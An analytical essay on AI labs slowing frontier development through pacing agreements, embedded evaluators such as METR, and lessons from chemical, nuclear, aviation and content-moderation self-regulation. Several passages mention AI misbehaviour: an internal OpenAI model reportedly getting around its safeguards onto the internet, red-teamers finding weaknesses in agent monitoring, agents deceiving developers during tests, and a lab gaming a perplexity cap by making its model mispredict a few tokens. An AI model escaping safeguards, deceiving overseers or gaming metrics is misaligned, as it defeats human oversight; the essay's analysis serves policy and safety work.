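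A pacing agreement that lasted as long as a typical cartel would be long enough to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Government support may make an agreement last longer. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow compare, the longest average duration is ten years, for Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support.

These figures may mislead because they cover only the cartels researchers know about. Most of the estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* imply that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. The hidden ones may have lasted longer because nobody caught them, or fallen apart before anybody noticed. A cartel can also last for years with little effect on prices, and a pacing agreement could easily last with little effect on the pace of development. Cartels in later samples don't appear less durable, though. Zhou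 reports in *Evaluating Leniency* that the cartels in a 2011 sample by Levenstein and Suslow lasted eight years on average.

Cheating ends fewer cartels than we would expect from the simple game. Levenstein and Suslow found that the most common causes of failure were new competitors and bargaining problems, especially when conditions changed and members had to renegotiate. A single holdout can be enough to end a cartel. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide lasted from January to November 1990 and collapsed after one major producer refused to cooperate.

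AI labs would have plenty to bargain over. Suppose one lab has a million chips and another has 300,000, and they agree that each may use 40% of them for frontier research. The larger lab gets 400,000 and the smaller one 120,000, so the smaller lab will probably ask for an equal number instead of an equal share. They would have to renegotiate whenever one of them built a data centre or found a way to do more with each chip. Oil producers avoid part of this problem because they can set quotas in barrels, which are a standard unit.

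Successful cartels rely on monitoring more than on punishment. Their members sell through a joint agency, or report regularly to each other or to a third party. They try to avoid price wars, which are expensive for all of them. Labs have an even stronger reason not to respond to cheating by racing again, because that would harm the public as well as the cheat. A milder penalty might be more credible. For example, a lab that used 45% of its chips for research under a 40% cap could have to stay at 35% for as long as it had exceeded the cap.

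### What evaluators can see now

A lab that breaks an agreement is harder to detect than a cartel member that cuts its prices, because customers see the lower price. A lab can train a better model and use it internally for months without outsiders knowing. Embedded evaluators are the labs' main answer to this problem, and Anthropic has gone furthest in trying them.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators for Anthropic. The company wants evaluators to own no shares in the developers they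 examine.

From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

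METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. This uncertainty would complicate enforcing a speed limit. If a pact had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times the old rate, the same evidence would be consistent with Anthropic being well within the limit or going at nearly double it.

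The public also has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other developers. This is a good reason, since publishing a lab's best methods would intensify the race that evaluators are supposed to help slow down, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk.

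Even so, the access mattered, because readers of Anthropic's public risk report in August could not have known that its models were at or near the company's early warning threshold. The public report put the speed-up that AI had brought to Anthropic's research at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold.

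OpenAI has tried something similar on a smaller scale. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, starting on 21 July, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read internal code and documents and interview staff, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise covered the system only as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it.

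One-off reviews like these would leave *k* uncomfortably long for a pact. If each review takes eleven weeks, a lab that starts cheating just after one ends can continue for about eleven weeks before the next is finished, even if the reviews run back to back. Evaluators who stay on site could shorten that delay if they were allowed to report a violation the same day. The right to redact evidence would therefore need a firm exception for whether a lab has broken the limit. Rivals need that information, though they don't need to see how the lab trains its models.

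If a lab breaks a pact, the others can punish it by going back to racing, so an evaluator can be useful even without the government sanctions that Karpf considers essential. But that threat does not work if the cheat has already built a lead that nobody can close, and then only a government could do much about it.

### Choosing something to measure

An evaluator can check some limits much more easily than others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, to stay in place until developers get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum.

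Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of pacing. Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss any progress made after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Larsen and colleagues add that a lab could cheat, since a model can be extremely capable without using the letter Z.

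That trick could work by changing the model's predictions for only 1% of the tokens in the test. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average loss, a penalty for giving the right token a low probability, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to an average loss of about 1.61. Suppose a developer trains a model with that perplexity to treat 1% of the test's tokens as almost impossible, with a loss of 20 each. The average loss rises to 0.99 × 1.61 + 0.01 × 20, or about 1.79, which raises the perplexity to about 6. If the minimum allowed perplexity were 5.5, the model would now comply, and hardly any user would notice the difference.

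Chips are harder to disguise, which is a good argument for capping the share that a lab uses for research. An evaluator would still have to know about all of the lab's chips, including any it rents from another company, and decide whether each job is research or serving customers. For a waiting period, evaluators would have to check whether researchers are using the new model before the period ends, which they could do with access logs if the logs are reliable.

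### Developers outside the pact

New competitors are one of the main reasons cartels fail, and the frontier labs have competitors close behind them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Those leads limit what a pact can achieve. However much the members slow down, the delay they can get before losing the lead is only as long as the lead. If the outsiders are nine months behind and the members halve their speed, the outsiders gain half a month every month and draw level after 18 months. In that time the members make nine months' worth of normal progress, so the pact delays the frontier by nine months. If the members stop completely, the outsiders draw level after nine months, and the delay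 is again nine months.

By Amodei's figures for China, an agreement among American companies alone could gain six months to a year, and a year is only the low end of the range he hopes for. An American company that refused to join would be a more immediate problem. If Meta stayed out and was three months behind, the other labs could gain only three months before it caught up. A law binding every American developer would solve that problem, but Chinese developers could still catch up.

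The calculation assumes that outsiders keep their normal speed, but they might not. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow Chinese progress, because Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distil from or steal. If Chinese progress fell to three quarters of its normal speed, catching up in the example would take 36 months instead of 18, and the delay would double to 18 months. But researchers and investors who dislike the slowdown could move to companies outside the pact and speed them up.

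Open-weight developers outside an agreement would complicate it even if they were friendly to it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that the best models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. This suggests that a long halt by the big labs would mostly delay capabilities that were about to become free anyway, unless the open-weight developers also slowed down. They might, since some of them learn from the big labs' models.

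American policy could also extend the lead by slowing China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to restrain China and, from what he knows of them, supports the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline is useful, but like sharing threat information, it is coordination at the mildest level.

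Lifland thinks all of this is too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He thinks an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

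Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement along these lines, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Governments could check the limits on training much more easily than the limits on research, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a few people with a whiteboard may be able to develop a dangerous research idea.

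Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If another nine months of work would make the next models safe, a domestic pact might be enough. If alignment would take ten years, a domestic pact would serve to start talks with China, and its value would depend almost entirely on whether those talks succeeded.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

The labs have already slowed down a little without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its summer pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and onto the internet.

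On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is much less favorable. Lifland reports that in its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, as the company says it will. Researchers can still use the six weeks to run smaller experiments and improve their methods, which makes up for much of the delay to the big run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even tripling the estimate would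 give only six to nine days.

The same model gives more credit to waiting periods, which directly limit AI's contribution to AI research. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence:

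| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits don't achieve more because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. These estimates all come from one model, so an error in it could affect all of them. Nobody has seen a takeoff to test the model against.

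They also measure only time, while Anthropic's main aim was better security. If six weeks of work stopped a foreign government from stealing the next model, it would preserve a lead of several months, which the labs could use for a longer slowdown. Calling that result a two-day delay would be misleading. Outsiders cannot tell whether the work achieves anything like this.

It is hard to tell how much of a delay this was. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff might be able to determine how much of a delay it was, and a real agreement would need someone to check this for every pause. Otherwise, labs could count their ordinary gaps between training runs as contributions to the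 slowdown.

Roger Dearnaley, one of the same commenters, explains why a worried lab might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. They would then see stopping as irresponsible. Anthropic said earlier in the year that a pause by one lab would mainly "change who the front-runner is", which Stephen Downes repeated in a comment on Amodei's September essay. If every lab believes it is the careful one, each can justify cheating on a pact as good for the public, in addition to having a selfish reason to cheat.

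### Would fewer labs be safer?

An agreement is easier to keep in a small group. Levenstein and Suslow give the textbook condition, in which a firm that cheats takes the whole industry's profit for one period and gets nothing afterwards. Cooperation holds if the discount factor *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams also usually reduces the danger.

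But rivals also watch each other, and the public loses some of that scrutiny when they disappear. In the earlier example, five labs with separate 4% risks have a combined risk of about 18%. With only two of those labs, the combined risk would be about 8%. Two labs would therefore still be safer than five unless the loss of scrutiny raised each lab's risk to almost 10%, more than double its original level.

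That comparison favors concentration because it treats the labs' risks as independent. Frontier labs use similar methods, so they could all make the same mistake. If they did, five labs would be little more dangerous than two, and there would be less reason to give up the extra critics that three more labs would provide.

Competitors' models give evaluators a useful comparison. When METR included models from developers other than Anthropic in its analysis, its estimate of the recent speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If only one developer had remained, METR would have lacked this comparison and might have been overconfident.

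Developers can make a pact without merging, and some people who want a slowdown would prefer more developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence to 2040 through slower research and more transparency, while spreading power across more companies and countries. That would preserve more critics, but it would also add parties to bargain with and labs to inspect. Under the textbook condition, going from five labs to ten raises the minimum *δ* needed to sustain an agreement from 0.8 to 0.9, so the plan depends on governments for much of the enforcement.

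Evaluation can also become too concentrated. METR took part in the reviews of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if its staff have a blind spot, they will probably miss the same thing at both companies. A pact could require a second, unrelated team at each lab, which would cost little compared with the chips being counted under the pact.

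## How similar oversight bodies have performed in other industries

The AI labs have let evaluators work inside their offices for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether this makes anyone safer. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, aircraft manufacturers and social media companies have policed themselves or each other for much longer. The nuclear utilities have the best record, but they also faced very little competition for customers and had a regulator that could close their plants.

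### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part.

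The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limit on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste by an amount they chose themselves. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The White House accord has a similar design, since it lists the controls an AI company should have but sets no standard for how safe its models must be.

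King and Lenox tested the programme with data that federal law requires factories to report. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far above or below that norm it was. If the norm is 100 units and a plant releases 120, its score is +20. If the norm falls to 90 the next year and the plant cuts its releases to 115, its score rises to +25 even though it pollutes less, because similar plants have made larger cuts.

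Members initially polluted more than comparable non-members and then reduced their pollution more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before.

When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on little data, because only firms that joined or left during the period could show an effect. They have good evidence that membership didn't speed up the clean-up, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it down.

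Later research supports the more damaging conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of reductions.

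But the same two economists found that Responsible Care prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year per 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

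Perhaps companies worked harder on accidents because accidents make the news and damage their own factories, whereas few people notice a plant that pollutes somewhat more than its neighbours. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. AI labs might similarly concentrate on preventing embarrassing incidents and neglect risks that outsiders can't see.

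King and Lenox thought the programme needed sanctions from informed outsiders. From 2005 it required members to get third-party certification. But in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after the change, and found no significant effect on accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect. Still, the results are discouraging for California's new law on AI auditors, under which hiring one is voluntary.

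### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects power plants. Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

Inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are much more demanding than a self-assessment. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. It described teams of about 20 people who visited each site every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each team studied the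 plant's data for two weeks, spent two more weeks on site, and watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

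Poor INPO ratings also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer sees the ratings and charges better-rated plants lower premiums. If a poor rating added $5 million a year to a premium, spending $3 million to fix the problem would pay for itself within a year. The insurer's board would also consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO, so members can't easily quit to avoid criticism.

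World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay their start-up until they had resolved specific safety issues. This is an encouraging precedent for AI labs that want to be able to pause, though these shutdowns and delays affected individual plants rather than the whole industry.

Peer pressure did not always get safety problems fixed. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. The problems continued for more than two years, until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant shut on 31 March 1987. According to TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, a page from a local campaign group, INPO's president called the plant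 "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". INPO then helped bring about the removal of the utility's leaders in 1988.

INPO also avoids a conflict of interest found in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute both writes drilling safety standards and lobbies for oil companies. An industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, and an AI standards body run by the labs could easily adopt the same rule against lobbying.

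### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

American nuclear plants now run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. In the 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have (its capacity factor), according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. The median for a closely related measure was above 93% at the end of 2024, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Unplanned shutdowns have also become much less common. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits self-regulation with much of the improvement in the plants' safety.

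INPO's effect on safety is difficult to isolate because every American operator belongs to it, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Safety may also have improved because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Ownership changed too. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales, perhaps because an unplanned shutdown costs more when a plant earns money only from the power it sells. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in this kind of research and finds a much smaller effect, which is no longer statistically significant without the data for 2008 and 2009. The new owners therefore probably don't explain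 most of the improvement, but this doesn't show that INPO caused it.

The regulator's record also has flaws. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. An industry body that seems to have everything under control could make it easier for a regulator to neglect its own work.

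INPO keeps its reports secret, so outsiders can't judge its inspections. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold safety reports it had received voluntarily, according to a Department of Justice summary. INPO argues that employees speak more frankly when they know their answers will stay private. But the public then has to trust the people who have seen the evidence, as it does with Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings.

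### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but relies on the manufacturers' own engineers for much of the checking. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who review parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The main advantage is that a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than an official could.

For decades the arrangement looked successful. The Deepwater Horizon commission called it a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights. Accidents per flight therefore fell by a factor of about 30 to 60. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the decline can't all be credited to delegation.

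The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched too steeply. In each crash, a single sensor gave false readings, and the pilots couldn't overcome MCAS's repeated commands.

A House committee investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Good Morning America reported its preliminary findings, in which the committee said that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In its final report, the committee blamed pressure to produce aircraft quickly, faulty design assumptions, a "culture of concealment" and conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings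 at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the aircraft had been "compliant and not safe".

WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report. Not everyone agreed that delegation was to blame. The FAA's head told Congress that the system wasn't broken, and a panel appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation in January 2020. But a review by aviation authorities from several countries had already found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had seen signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived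 the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA had enough power, since it could refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a whole fleet, but it lacked independent knowledge of what Boeing had built. In December 2020, Congress tried to fix this with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

Amodei's proposal to test AI models like aircraft could have the same problem if a lab's own staff decided which systems needed close review. Embedded evaluators are better placed because they are employed by METR, not Anthropic. They would still depend on the lab to tell them about a new system unless they had the right to look for themselves.

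### A shared database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, though each company still decides what to remove. For example, when YouTube removes an execution video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and Facebook can then find copies on its own service without receiving the video.

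The forum faced a severe test in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. Members of the forum shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions. The companies were able to act together quickly, but these figures don't show how many copies Facebook would have caught without the shared hashes.

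A determined user can also turn to another platform. When a gunman livestreamed a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes, but a copy on another site, Streamable, got more than three million views.

In her 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised agreements among platforms to remove material or users without adequate outside oversight. Douek accepts that some cooperation is valuable, especially against images of child abuse, which the law defines fairly clearly. Terrorist material is harder to define, because the same video of an atrocity may be propaganda when a terrorist group posts it and evidence when a human rights group does.

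The database makes mistakes harder to correct. If one company wrongly adds a journalist's video, several others may remove it too, and the journalist may never learn why. Smaller companies without moderators are likely to accept the large companies' choices, which gives the large companies more power over what people can say. Douek also worries that a joint body makes the decisions look more legitimate than they are. Governments can get material removed by urging platforms to use such a body, without passing a law that a court could review.

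A case at Meta shows how one database error can spread. Meta had added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to its database of images for automatic removal. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta kept the cartoon in the database until its Oversight Board took up the case. An error in a database shared between companies could be harder to trace than this one, which involved a single company with an appeals process.

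The forum has since become a separate nonprofit with its own staff and an advisory committee that includes officials and civil society groups. It publishes annual summaries of what the database contains. But technology companies still control its board, and outsiders have no general right to inspect the hashes, so they can't calculate the error rate independently.

The American labs' efforts to stop distillation could raise the same problem. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared a list of users suspected of copying their models, a university researcher who sent unusually many questions for a legitimate experiment could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at once. The labs could reduce the harm by telling people why they were on the list and letting an outsider hear appeals.

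### Conditions for success

The four arrangements differ most in who can find a problem and who can do something about it:

| Arrangement | Sanctions | Independence | Transparency | Public backing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, not used in the years King and Lenox studied | Self-assessment at first; outside certifiers from 2005 | Public emissions data, from a federal reporting law | No regulator enforced the codes | Pollution no better or worse; probably fewer accidents |
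| INPO | Poor grades, higher premiums, suspension | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities; utility executives on the board | Reports stay secret | NRC can close a plant | Large improvement; INPO's share unknown |
| Boeing's delegated certification | FAA can withhold a certificate or ground aircraft | Boeing employees check Boeing | FAA depended on Boeing's disclosures | Required by law | Long fall in accidents, then two crashes |
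| Counter-terrorism forum | Few | Companies control the board | Summaries only; closed database | Officials advise but don't regulate | Quick sharing; unknown rate of error |

INPO's record suggests that confidential inspections can be useful as long as the results reach people who can act on them. INPO shares its grades with executives at rival utilities and an insurer, and it makes sure that the NRC learns of violations if a utility doesn't report them. Responsible Care's certifiers had no comparable regulator to support them, and the FAA had the power to act but lacked the information.

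Only one of these four cases, INPO, is a clear success, so they can't establish which of its features mattered most. Other experience supports the need for a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have access similar to that of inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but no insurer or licensing agency enforces their findings. One fairly simple improvement would be to send the unredacted findings to a regulator, which could act on the risks while keeping the research methods secret.

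### Where the comparison with AI fails

A small number of companies should make peer pressure easier. Responsible Care had about 160 members in 1996 and INPO has 22, while there are about five leading American AI developers. But INPO also depends on borrowed staff, and it expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. In AI, a borrowed inspector would come from a direct competitor and might take the inspected company's best ideas back to their employer, so AI labs would probably have to rely on evaluators from outside the industry.

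In INPO's early years, the utilities mostly had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so a plant that shut down for repairs didn't lose its customers to another utility. An accident at one plant also threatened all the others, because the public might turn against nuclear power. AI labs share some of that risk, but a lab that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, and an accident at OpenAI might send some of its customers to Anthropic. An insurance discount of a few million dollars would hardly matter to a lab that expected to earn a billion from an early release.

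AI also changes much faster than a nuclear plant, which may run for decades with the same basic design. A lab inspected every two years would release several generations of models between visits. Since 2014, INPO has monitored performance data continuously as well as inspecting plants periodically, and its monitoring staff review the plants together twice a quarter. AI evaluators would need to monitor labs at least as often, and to revise their tests as new capabilities appeared.

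AI accidents are also harder to see. Airliner crashes are public, and King and Lenox could study pollution only because the law made factories report it. They warned that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. An AI agent can deceive its developers during an internal test without causing any damage that outsiders would see. State laws now require developers to report critical incidents, but researchers would also need a consistent count of minor ones to tell whether oversight was working. The industries above could learn from disasters and continue operating, but if the most serious warnings about AI are right, the labs may not be able to do the same.

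The last difficulty is that AI labs have foreign rivals. A Chinese reactor doesn't take customers from a utility in Pennsylvania, so nuclear operators in the two countries have little commercial reason to keep safety lessons from each other. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include two Chinese power companies, and peers from different countries review each other's plants. American AI labs accuse Chinese ones of copying their models and are unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into their offices. Even INPO shares less abroad than it did because American export controls have become more complex, according to its account in the NRC report.
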